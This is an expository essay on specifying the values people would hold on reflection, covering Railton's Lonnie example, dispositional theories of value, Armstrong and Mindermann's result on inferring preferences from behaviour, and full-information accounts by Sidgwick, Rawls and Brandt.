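# Specifying the values people would hold on reflection, without assuming in advance what is valuable

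## What it would mean to specify the values people would hold on reflection

Many philosophers hold that what is good for a person depends on what that person would want or approve of with better information, fewer contradictions or more time to think. The idea belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what judgements of value are about and what, if anything, makes them true. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces one influential version to John Stuart Mill, who proposed that if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that one does more for her well-being. Sobel counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the many who later developed or endorsed similar accounts.

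Anyone writing a usable specification of the values people would hold on reflection has to say which attitudes to start from, what to change in the person, why the person should care about the outcome, and whether there is only one outcome. They have to do this without assuming a list of valuable things, because the specification is meant to produce that list.

### What Lonnie wants, would want and has reason to want

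Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach and craves milk. He is dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, history and surroundings, and who reasons flawlessly about how to achieve his ends. If asked what he would want himself to want in Lonnie's place, Lonnie-Plus might well choose the clear fluids, even though he knows exactly how distasteful Lonnie would find them.

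Lonnie now values milk. His craving is an evaluative attitude, a term that covers any desire, preference, commitment or judgement by which someone counts a thing as good, bad, better or worse. On reflection, he would value clear fluids, at least for someone in his condition. In Railton's story, he also has reason to value clear fluids, so it is easy to treat what he would value on reflection and what he has reason to value as the same thing.

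Suppose instead that Lonnie-Plus, who knows all the facts, did not care whether Lonnie spent the week ill, and that the illness would not interfere with anything else he cared about. Lonnie-Plus would then have no reason to want Lonnie to drink the fluids. A philosopher who thinks illness is bad for people whatever they want would say that Lonnie still has reason to drink them, while one who thinks reasons come from a person's own ends would disagree. Railton accepts such results. He writes that some people might need rather unappetising things in order to flourish, and he would rather call such ends immoral or philistine than deny that they are part of those people's good.

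Even a perfect account of what Lonnie would value on reflection does not show what he has reason to value without a further step. Some philosophers supply that step by defining what he has reason to value as what he would value on reflection, while others argue that his reasons are prior to what he would value on reflection. A record of what Lonnie orders in cafés requires still more steps, since it is at best evidence of what he values now.

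### Four ways for present values to go wrong

Railton looks beyond what people now value because present desires often come from ignorance, confusion or lack of thought, as hindsight shows. If I would wish, knowing more, that I had never pursued something, my wanting it now does little to show that it is part of my good. That seems right, but it covers quite different kinds of error. Lonnie's trip, with some details added, can illustrate four of them.

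Lonnie craves milk because he wrongly believes it will make him feel better. If that belief were corrected, he would no longer have this reason to drink milk, but he would still want to feel better. Sobel's example of a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, works the same way if her aim is a happy marriage.

Suppose Lonnie has a free week and prefers the coast to the mountains, the mountains to the capital, and the capital to the coast. A travel agent who charges a small fee for each change of booking can get him to switch three times, so that he pays three fees and ends up with his original booking. Lonnie therefore has some reason to give up one of these preferences. But he may already know all three places well, and nothing more he could learn about them might settle which preference to give up.

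Railton's story also has a second traveller, Tad, who falls ill in the same way, drinks clear fluids and feels better. Suppose that Lonnie resents this, wants Tad to be sick again, and is ashamed of wanting it. He then has a desire that Tad be sick and a desire not to want that, and neither need depend on a factual mistake. Sobel reports Michael Smith's argument that philosophers who derive reasons from desires have no rationale for favouring a desire about one's desires over whichever desire is stronger. If Smith is right, these philosophers have no grounds for assuming that the shame reflects what Lonnie really values.

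The last case, also from Sobel, is a failure of imagination. Someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it after one bite. If Lonnie were that person, he could read every accurate description of pineapple and still not know what it is like to eat it, which bears on whether to choose it. This could be called a mistake about means, if we assume that he already wants pleasant tastes and doesn't realize that pineapple has one. That reading is harder to defend for parenthood or a religious vocation, because the experience may give a person a new aim, not just a new way to achieve an old one.

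Only the milk case is plainly a mistake about means. Correcting such a mistake doesn't require a theory of idealised values, because we can take the person's aims as given and point out what serves them. In the other cases, reflection has to change the aims themselves, by dropping one, ranking two or adding another, and it is much less clear what principle should guide those changes.

### Being wrong without independent values

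The most direct explanation of how people can be wrong about what to value would be that there are facts about value, just as there are facts about the height of a mountain, but many philosophers doubt that such facts exist. Railton (2003), in *Facts and values*, identifies three arguments as the most important ones for separating values from facts: the arguments from rational determinability, from internalism and from ontological "queerness". Roughly, the first is that two people can go on disagreeing about ultimate values even when they have all the evidence and neither has reasoned badly. The second is that value is tied to motivation in a way that ordinary facts are not, and the third is that facts with such a tie would be unlike anything else in the world.

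Idealisation appeals to people who take these doubts seriously but are equally convinced that Lonnie is getting something wrong. The symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) discusses theories that analyse value as a disposition to take a favourable attitude to something under suitable conditions. In the opening paper, Michael Smith presents this analysis as a way to reconcile two features of value judgements that seem to conflict. They look like beliefs, which can be false, but they also seem to motivate the people who make them, which on a common view only desires can do. Smith thinks that if a value judgement is a belief about what one would desire under suitable conditions, it can be false and still have a conceptual link with desire. Loeb (1995), a critic of such theories, also thinks they appeal partly because they describe a person's good in terms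 of her motivations, which may be hypothetical.

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his symposium paper, reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology, so his theory posits nothing that we do not have to believe in anyway. The theory is subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but it allows that we can be wrong about what is valuable.

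### The general schema

Most specifications of this kind have a common form:

*x* is valuable for person *A* if and only if, and because, *I*(*A*) has attitude *E* toward *x*.

Here *I* is the idealisation procedure, the stated set of changes that turns the actual person, *A*, into the one whose attitudes count. *I*(*A*) is the resulting person, Lonnie-Plus in Railton's case, and *E* is the evaluative attitude that matters. Idealising subjectivism is the view that some completed version of this schema is true, meaning that a thing is valuable relative to a person because that person would value it after an idealisation procedure.

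The schema is close to empty until someone fills in the letters. Lewis starts from a similar formula, on which something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He finds five open questions in it: what the favourable attitude is, what category of thing it is directed at, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds by necessity or merely happens to hold. The schema above answers the fourth question by naming a single person.

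Different authors fill the places differently. Murphy (1999) points out that Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information, while Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts. Murphy also notes that, of the three, only Railton looks to what a person would want herself to want. The attitude *E* also needs a negative counterpart. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, observes that if having a cat is good for me because I love cats, we still need to decide what to say about someone who hates them. One proposal is that *not* having a cat is good for that person; a more recent one is that having a cat is bad for them. The formula in Kelley's *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* also allows for degrees, since a thing is good for someone "to the extent that" the person values it under the proper conditions.

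### Constituting and tracking

"Because" is the most important word in the schema philosophically, since it distinguishes the claim that idealised attitudes *constitute* value from the claim that they *track* it. A jury's verdict makes the defendant a convicted man, so the jury can't be wrong about whether he is convicted. The verdict is also evidence of whether he committed the crime, and the jury can be wrong about that. Idealised attitudes constitute value if they are related to it as the verdict is to conviction, and track value if they are related to it as the verdict is to guilt.

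Someone who believes in values independent of all minds could accept the schema with "because" left out. They might think that full knowledge includes knowledge of what is good, so that a fully informed person always ends up wanting it. What Lonnie-Plus wants would then exactly match what is good for Lonnie, but Lonnie-Plus would want it because it is good. Sobel's definition of subjectivism about well-being excludes this view, since it requires that the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" the truth about what is good for someone.

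Whether idealised attitudes track value or constitute it matters when a procedure gives a shocking result. If idealised Lonnie does not mind being ill, a philosopher who thinks his attitudes track value can conclude that the idealisation went wrong. One who thinks they constitute value has to accept that the illness is not bad for him, or else find a fault in the procedure other than the answer itself. Lewis raises a related worry. If our dispositions settle what is valuable, then it may seem that different dispositions would have made different things valuable. He says that his theory does not quite imply this, but comes "too close for comfort".

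It also matters for defending the procedure. Courts hear witnesses because witnesses help to establish who did it. If there were no fact about guilt independent of the verdict, that reason would disappear. Critics similarly charge that idealising subjectivists have no good reason to idealise. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, begins by observing that philosophers who construct normative facts from our responses rarely count all of our actual responses.

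Railton's own position does not fit neatly on either side. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie, he says, because of facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances, and these facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want what he wants. He compares this to an ideally informed judge of radioactive decay who gives a certain event a probability of one in five. The physics explains the judgement, not the other way round. On this account the idealised wants track facts about Lonnie and his circumstances, but these include his existing tastes and his capacity to acquire new ones, and would be different if Lonnie were different. So a philosopher can reject values independent of all minds without holding that hypothetical desires create value, even though Sobel lists Railton among the supporters of the full-information approach.

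### Neutrality, determinacy and authority

Any completed version of the schema can be tested against three requirements. *Neutrality* requires its author to state and justify the procedure without assuming which things are valuable. "What Lonnie would want if he were a decent person" fails because applying it requires a view of what decency is. Neutral wording is not enough. "What Lonnie would want after reading these ten books" contains no evaluative term, but if the author chose the books because they turn readers into hedonists, the justification still assumes what is valuable.

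*Determinacy* is the requirement that the procedure yield one set of values, or at least one answer to the question someone is asking. It allows ties. Railton sees no problem with the possibility that several sets of wants might appeal equally to Lonnie-Plus, in which case more than one way of living would be best for Lonnie. It would be a problem if Lonnie-Plus firmly recommended either the coast or the mountains depending on the order in which he learned the facts. Railton suggests that we can work out what a fully informed person would want by adding up many small changes of belief, but he concedes that this depends on the order not mattering in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'".

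*Authority* is the requirement that the actual person have reason to care what the procedure yields. Smith's opening paper in the symposium contains a good test. Someone in the middle of a decision thinks, "Yes, this option is prima facie desirable, but so what? I don't care". Smith argues that if this thought were coherent, it would be hard to see how deliberation could ever lead to action. Railton does not ask this much of morality. He follows David Hume, whose sensible knave can agree that his conduct is unjust and still ask why he should care, without misunderstanding the word. Railton wants a closer link between a person's own good and what she cares about. If she became vividly convinced that, on full reflection, she would want herself not to want something, she would presumably feel that this counted against pursuing it, although he grants that the effect may be "merely psychological"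 and not a demand of reason.

Subjectivists often express the same concern by saying that a person's good must "fit" her or "resonate" with her and must not be "alien" to her. *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022) argues that no statement of this idea is distinct, exclusive and explicit enough to support subjectivism. If the argument works, subjectivists lose a reason for preferring their view to its rivals. The requirement of authority would still stand, because Lonnie can ask why he should listen to Lonnie-Plus whether or not anyone can define resonance.

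Each requirement added to the reflection procedure settles more of what a person would value, but is harder to defend without a prior view about which of his attitudes should survive. In the example of Lonnie's week abroad, giving him only the relevant facts settles whether he would want the milk, but may not settle his choice of holiday or his spite toward Tad. Requiring consistent preferences as well means he can no longer rank the destinations in a circle, but doesn't determine which preference he should give up. A rule that desires about desires always win would settle the spite, but it ranks his shame above his resentment before he has begun to reflect. Requiring vivid empathy might also remove the spite, but we would then need a reason why the procedure should make Lonnie warmer rather than cooler.

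Neither the sparse procedure nor the rich one automatically has more authority. A procedure that changes too little leaves in place the errors that gave Lonnie a reason to look beyond his present desires. If it changes a great deal, his advice may come from someone who knows everything but whose concerns he cannot recognise as his own, and he could fairly ask why that advice should matter to him.

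## Identifying a person's present values from behaviour and judgement

An idealisation procedure changes a person in some way, such as by giving him more knowledge, so working out what Lonnie would want if he knew more requires first identifying what he values now. That means deciding what counts as valuing something and how an observer could detect it. The obvious candidates for what Lonnie values are what he chooses, what he feels a desire for, which desires he wants to have, and what he judges best after thinking it over.

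### Candidates that disagree

Suppose Nora chooses cake over salad at lunch every day out of habit. Most days she actually feels like eating the salad. She wishes she didn't, because salad reminds her of her miserable teenage dieting, and she wants to be rid of every appetite that dates from it. But when she thinks about her blood sugar, she concludes that salad is the better lunch. Her choices favour cake, her felt desire and considered judgement favour salad, and her desire about her desires is to stop wanting salad.

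It matters which of these the procedure starts from, even if it only corrects Nora's beliefs. If she learned that salad makes no difference to her blood sugar, her considered judgement would lose its basis, but her appetite for salad might not change.

Choices are the easiest evidence of values to record, but they depend on what the chooser believes as well as what she values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the tin contains it. Many values also never show up in a choice. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one.

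Felt desires seldom amount to a ranking of whole options. Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, argues that the mental states behind a choice are often evaluations of particular aspects of the options. Nora may like the crunch of a salad and the sweetness of a cake without having a desire that settles which she wants for lunch overall. An account that begins with felt desires therefore needs a rule for combining them that can't be found in Nora's feelings themselves.

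A person's desires about their own desires may not show which appetites they identify with. Michael Smith's objection to ranking such desires above stronger ones applies here too, and Nora's wish to lose her appetite for salad may be as much a product of the dieting as the appetite is.

Considered judgements are also difficult to rely on, because they don't always determine what a person does. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines a person's will as her final deliberate judgements of preference across all possible futures, which determine what she voluntarily does. The paper adapts this definition from Thomas Hobbes, who described the will as the last appetite or aversion before an action. Nora's case doesn't fit both parts of the definition, because her deliberate judgement is for salad but doesn't determine what she does.

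Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) make a more selective proposal in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they treat values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want a place that is open and suits an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value. This distinction suits an idealisation procedure better than a bare ranking does, since correcting a belief should change only the instrumental criteria. But Nora would have to report her criteria for something she does out of habit, and she might make them up.

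### One record, several explanations

An observer who had settled on one of these candidates would still have to discover Nora's attitudes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann ask how much behaviour can reveal about a person's attitudes. They study inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what someone values from what she does. These methods usually assume that people choose optimally, or would if not for random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption because human errors are often systematic.

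In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a policy π gives the action that a person takes in each situation. A reward function *R* represents what she values by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all her reasoning, biases and habits. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, to set aside the problem of limited evidence.

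Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that leads from that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward function at all. Here are three explanations of Nora's lunches:

| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of salad | How she chooses |
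|---|---|---|---|
| Rational chooser | 1 | 0 | Takes what she values more |
| Contrary chooser | −1 | 0 | Takes what she values less |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever she values |

All of them predict cake every day. Someone who wanted to give Nora the lunch she values would bring her cake if she were the rational chooser and salad if she were the contrary one. The row for the creature of habit could contain any numbers. Nora as described above belongs in that row, with a higher number for salad if her felt desires are what count. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result from Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy an agent follows on behalf of someone whose reward function it doesn't know, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

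Observing more of Nora's lunches doesn't show which explanation is correct, because all three can fit the new observations. Suppose the canteen starts charging extra for cake, and Nora pays up to two euros more before she switches to salad. If she is rational, cake is worth about two euros more to her than salad. If she is contrary, her values are all reversed, including the value she places on money, and she picks the worst option each time. If she acts from habit, her habit depends on the price.

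Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this ambiguity from two better-known ones. Multiplying all of Nora's values by ten would change neither her choices nor her preferences, so an observer can ignore the difference. A few choices in one setting may also fit several different preferences. An observer who assumes that she chooses optimally can separate these by watching her in enough settings, but this doesn't work when the planner is unknown.

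### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They argue as follows. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it in one simple operation, by applying the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But a short program can also turn the policy into any of three "degenerate" pairs:

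- a planner that follows the policy regardless, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else;
- the same planner and reward function with both reversed.

These pairs cannot be much more complex than the policy, so they are all nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. They resemble the rows of the table, but they are much stranger when applied to a whole life. For example, a pair that treats Nora as rational would imply that she values every typo and wrong turn just because she made it.

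The pair that people would consider correct also has a reversed counterpart, which combines the opposite values with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever values it is given. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour, and describing it takes only two extra minus signs. If those signs add two bits to the description, and each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the reversed explanation of Nora's behaviour is still a quarter as probable as the original.

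Armstrong and Mindermann prove less than they claim in their informal theorem, which is that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the "reasonable" one. They prove that, relative to a "reasonable" programming language, the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity and the reversed pair is close in complexity to the reasonable one. (In a contrived language, a single character could stand for the reasonable pair.) They only conjecture that the reasonable pair is *not* close to the minimum.

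The evidence for the conjecture is suggestive at best. Armstrong and Mindermann cite how intricate human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating values from errors. But Nora's policy already includes all her biases, so any explanation of it has to be complex, and the shortest one might still use her real values. Disagreement about what is rational is a different problem, because it makes it unclear which pair is the intended one.

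A preference for simplicity might therefore lead to the right answer, but the proofs show that it could favour that answer only by a small margin. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the difficulty. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but would probably allow others.

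A similar construction might also stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe, so one could object that the argument proves too much. But a bad separation is tolerable for a physicist who only wants to predict events. It isn't for someone who wants to act on Nora's values, because the reversed pair predicts her lunches perfectly but implies that she should have the ones she turns down.

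### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner, the reward function or both that nobody can deduce from observation alone. These assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what approximately rational behaviour looks like, for example "Nora usually takes what she values more". More data of the same kind can't replace such an assumption, because data can help us choose between explanations only where their predictions differ, and all compatible pairs of planner and reward function make the same predictions about everything Nora does. Yet people attribute values to each other all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions.

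The online essay *Normative assumptions* illustrates how specific such assumptions can be. People who have just heard a high but irrelevant number will offer more for a product than people who have heard a low one. Suppose that offers shift in the same way when the seller first compliments or insults the buyer, and again when the buyer knows that the exchange will be broadcast. The essay treats the effect of the number as a bias, the effect of the broadcast as perfectly rational, and the effect of the private insult as something in between. Distinguishing these cases requires a theory of what should and shouldn't matter to people, which makes it harder to stay neutral about what is valuable even before any idealisation begins.

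A reader commenting on *Normative assumptions* makes the same point about circular preferences. Someone who enjoys cycling through the options is paying for entertainment. If Lonnie liked changing his holiday booking, paying the travel agent three fees would not show that anything was wrong with his preferences.

It is less clear how much an observer has to assume. In an online discussion of the result, a commenter gave Armstrong the example of someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves. The commenter thought this was enough to rule out the reversed reward functions, and probably the indifferent one. Armstrong answered that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, but that so many would remain that the observer would end up specifying the right one by hand. The commenter replied that simple tests exclude large classes of functions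 at once. Neither of them showed how many tests would be enough. Making the sandwich is also evidence against the reversed values only if we already assume that people tend to do what they want.

### What behaviour identifies when the planner is fixed

Much recent work still assumes a model of how people choose and studies what their behaviour reveals under that model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics. Both fields assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Even under this assumption, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

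*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the remaining ambiguity exactly for people who choose better actions more often, but not always. Suppose the observer knows where each action leads and how heavily the person discounts the future. Behaviour still fixes the reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". One can attach an arbitrary bonus Φ(*s*) to every situation *s* and replace the reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* by

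*r*(*s*, *a*) + βE[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*),

where *s*′ is the next situation, E is the expected value and β is the discount factor. Along any course of action, the added terms cancel except for the bonus attached to the starting situation. That bonus is the same whatever the person does, so her choices don't change.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) contains a simpler case. In this kind of model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If Nora took cake on nine days out of ten, the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1, about −0.11 and −2.30, would serve as her values for cake and salad. Like the degenerate reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does, these values reproduce her behaviour perfectly but add no information to the record of it.

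*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that observers can narrow the possibilities with further assumptions or with observations from additional environments. It adds that a learned reward is a basis for welfare analysis only if it has a "structural interpretation". A number that predicts Nora's lunch choices may not measure how good those lunches are for her.

Some work also relaxes assumptions about the planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) allows for the cost of gathering information. It gives a set of inequalities that a person's choices satisfy if and only if they are consistent with maximising utility while taking that cost into account. Choices can therefore refute this model of the planner. If they don't, the observer can narrow the utilities and information costs only to a set of possibilities.

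These methods can be very useful where their assumptions roughly hold. Rawat and Rust describe a model that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumptions roughly hold in this case because most travellers want to reach their destination and are fairly good at it. They are much less plausible for habits, temptations and confusions like Nora's, which are among the main reasons to idealise people's values.

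Beliefs cause a similar problem. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study AI agents that choose optimally and whose utility the observer can measure. In one example, a medical system has learned exactly what its treatments do in one population, and then has to treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen but favour opposite treatments. Similarly, someone who knew what Nora valued, and trusted her reasoning, might still be unable to say what she would choose in unfamiliar situations, and idealisation procedures involve many of them.

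### Looking inside, asking, and inferring values from other values

Besides behaviour, the way a person reaches a decision could be evidence of what they value. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, either because she wants the money and thinks she will win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and thinks he will win. Her call fits both explanations, but the algorithm in her head could distinguish them, since it would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second.

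This works only if the observer knows which part of the algorithm represents the cards and which represents her chance of winning. Armstrong gives an example in which complete knowledge of an agent's algorithm does not reveal what the agent values. The agent presses one button until an outsider operates a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider operates it again, and so on. The agent may value the first button and be overridden by the switch, it may value the second and be released by the switch, or the switch may change what it values.

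A human brain has far more structure than this agent, and some of that structure may store values. To find it, the observer would need an account of what makes a brain state a desire and not a belief or a habit. That account would still be an assumption, but it would be about minds. A philosopher could perhaps defend it without taking a view on whether cake or salad is worth wanting, which would make it a more neutral assumption.

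Asking Nora what she values seems simpler, but *Normative assumptions* objects that people lie and have biases. It adds that labelling statements as lies in a database would not solve this, because the labels would be human statements too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about their values, and 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process. This suggests that people recognise themselves in the results, but that recognition is also a judgement about their own values, open to the same objections.

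How much this matters depends on the procedure's input. If the procedure treats Nora's considered judgements only as evidence of a hidden reward function, trusting them is a normative assumption. If it idealises the judgements themselves, there is no hidden function to recover, and most of the planner problem disappears. We would still have to ask whether she is sincere, whether she would say the same next Sunday, and why her judgement should count for more than her appetite. Choosing her judgements as the input is still a normative assumption, but it is at least easier to see than one made in interpreting her.

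The last reply uses the relations among a person's values. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion would threaten other things that the cousin presumably values, such as health. He proposes that the value *V* of an outcome *o* to a person is

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ),

where *r*(*o*) is the value of *o* for its own sake, and Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ) is the difference that *o* makes, according to her beliefs, to the expected value of whether some other outcome *x*ᵢ occurs. Suppose that Miriam counts having flu as −100 and avoiding it as 0, and believes that a vaccination would reduce her risk from 40 to 10 per cent. Her expected loss falls from 40 to 10, so being vaccinated has an instrumental value of 30 to her. An observer who knows how she feels about flu can predict that she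 will value the vaccination, and one who sees her being vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu.

De Font-Reaulx offers this as a way to infer the many values that people never have occasion to display from the few that they do. He treats the fact that different values can produce the same behaviour as a separate problem. His formula leaves that problem unsolved because it still holds if every value in it changes sign. For example, Miriam would go to the same clinic if she welcomed flu, disliked being vaccinated and always did the opposite of what she valued.

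The relations between a person's values do let an observer assume less. An observer who can take one value as given, such as Miriam's dislike of being ill, can infer many of her other values from it, provided that she is instrumentally rational and the observer knows her beliefs. Values that serve no further end, which may include Nora's appetite for salad, are harder to infer this way. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what to do when the beliefs are false. A person who smokes only because he thinks it has a negligible effect on his health still values smoking now, so an accurate description of his present values has to include it.

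## Adding information: what a fully informed self would want

A smoker who thinks smoking hardly affects his health wants to smoke partly because of a false belief, and the natural remedy is to tell him the truth and see what he wants then. Sidgwick worked out an early version of this idea in *Methods of Ethics* (1874). Later versions came from the philosophers Roderick Firth, Rawls, Brandt and Lewis, the economist John Harsanyi, and Railton, whose essay about Lonnie is now the first chapter of his *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). All of these versions add information, but they differ in who receives it, what else changes in that person, and which of the resulting attitudes counts.

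| Author | Whose attitudes count | What the procedure adds | Which attitude counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick (1874) | The person, at the time of choosing | Accurate and vivid foresight of the consequences of every available course of action | What he would desire and seek on the whole |
| Firth (1952) | An ideal observer, the same for everyone | Knowledge of all non-moral facts, unlimited imagination, impartiality, calm and consistency | The observer's reaction, such as approval |
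| Rawls (1971) | The person, planning a life | The relevant facts, including what each plan would be like to carry out, and careful reflection | The choice of a plan |
| Brandt (1979) | The person, after a kind of therapy | Repeated and vivid exposure to relevant facts | The desires that survive or arise |
| Harsanyi (1982) | The person | All relevant facts, very careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind | Preferences |
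| Railton (1986) | An idealised version of the person | Full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless reasoning about means | What he would want his actual self to want |
| Lewis (1989) | "We", whoever that includes | The fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing | A desire to desire it |

### Foresight that includes feeling

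Sidgwick begins with Thomas Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. For simplicity, he considers only what someone desires for its own sake and for himself. An obvious objection is that people often desire things they know are bad for them on the whole, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. Sidgwick replies that the drinker foresees the after-effects but does not feel in advance the aversion they will arouse, which is stronger than the desire for the champagne. Because the drinker already has the relevant true belief, Sidgwick asks for a forecast that is "emotional as well as intellectual". Most later authors also mean more by information than a list of facts.

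Sidgwick then makes two adjustments. Some things disappoint us when we get them, even apart from their side effects, so a desire shows only what seems good at the time. Prudent people also learn not to long for what they can't get by trying, such as fine weather or perfect health, though they still think these things just as good. He therefore suggests that the desirable is what someone would desire if they thought they could get it by their own efforts and foresaw perfectly what having it would be like.

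A thing that is desirable in this sense may still be a bad choice because of what comes with it, so Sidgwick needs a separate account of a person's good on the whole. He thinks it is not enough that the person would never regret the choice, because some ways of living change what people want. Someone could live until death as a "contented pig" and never miss the better life he might have had. The formula in the table therefore uses what he would want *now*, before any such change. This protects a young man who is still deciding how to live, but it does much less for one who has already become the pig, since he might foresee every alternative accurately and want none of them.

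Sidgwick accepted this definition as intelligible and noted that it introduces no value judgement, because it mentions only facts about what people desire or would desire. But he thought it closer to common sense that a calm desire for one's good on the whole has authority over desires that conflict with it. He therefore preferred to define my good as what I would desire if my desires were in harmony with reason and I had only my own existence to consider. This definition is somewhat less neutral than the first, which later authors quote, but it accounts for that authority.

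### Whole plans and suitable states of mind

Rawls applies a similar test to plans of life. A person's good is the plan he would choose if he knew all the relevant facts and had carefully considered what it would be like to carry out each plan. Considering whole plans helps because a person's desires compete. Suppose that Lonnie, fully informed, would want to train as a surgeon and also to spend the same years travelling. Both desires would pass if we tested them separately, and he would still not know what to do. To choose a plan, he has to weigh one against the other, which means comparing very different lives. Some critics think nobody could do that.

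In an online essay on theories of this type, crazy88 and a co-author quote Harsanyi's definition of a person's rational preferences as those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned carefully, and was in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". The last condition addresses problems that information can't fix. Lonnie might know everything about dehydration and still choose badly because he feels ill and homesick. But to apply the condition, we need to know what rational choice is. If we decide that a state of mind is conducive to it because people in that state choose sensible things, we have already assumed some values.

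### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt describes something closer to a procedure that a person could go through. He calls it cognitive psychotherapy, although it isn't the clinical treatment with a similar name. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the procedure applies to intrinsic desires, meaning desires that would persist if the person put all thoughts about the desired thing's probable consequences out of her mind. To test such a desire, she represents relevant information to herself repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it survives this process or is produced by it, and irrational if it can't survive.

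Brandt also restricts what may influence her, excluding other people's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Under this procedure, a doctor may show a smoker how much her lung capacity has fallen but may not tell her that a sensible woman would quit. Sennett explains that Brandt thinks each of the excluded influences could introduce someone else's values.

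Brandt's account includes repetition because he thinks people acquire many desires by association and can lose them in a similar way. Someone who has disliked all dogs since a terrier bit her as a child probably wouldn't change if she were told once that most dogs don't bite. But if she reminds herself, each time she feels the aversion, how the dog in front of her differs from the terrier, the aversion may fade. Being told once is enough in cases like those in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995). A thirsty man loses his desire for the liquid in a glass as soon as he learns that it is poison, because he wanted it only to quench his thirst.

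*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on the theory, describes a desire that the procedure might extinguish. A person of 20 knows that at 60 he will greatly fear dying from lung cancer, but 60 is too far away for him to worry about now. Like Sidgwick's champagne drinker, he already knows the relevant facts. If he pictured that fear in detail whenever he wanted a cigarette, his desire to take up smoking might disappear. This would be a bigger change than deciding not to smoke while still wanting to.

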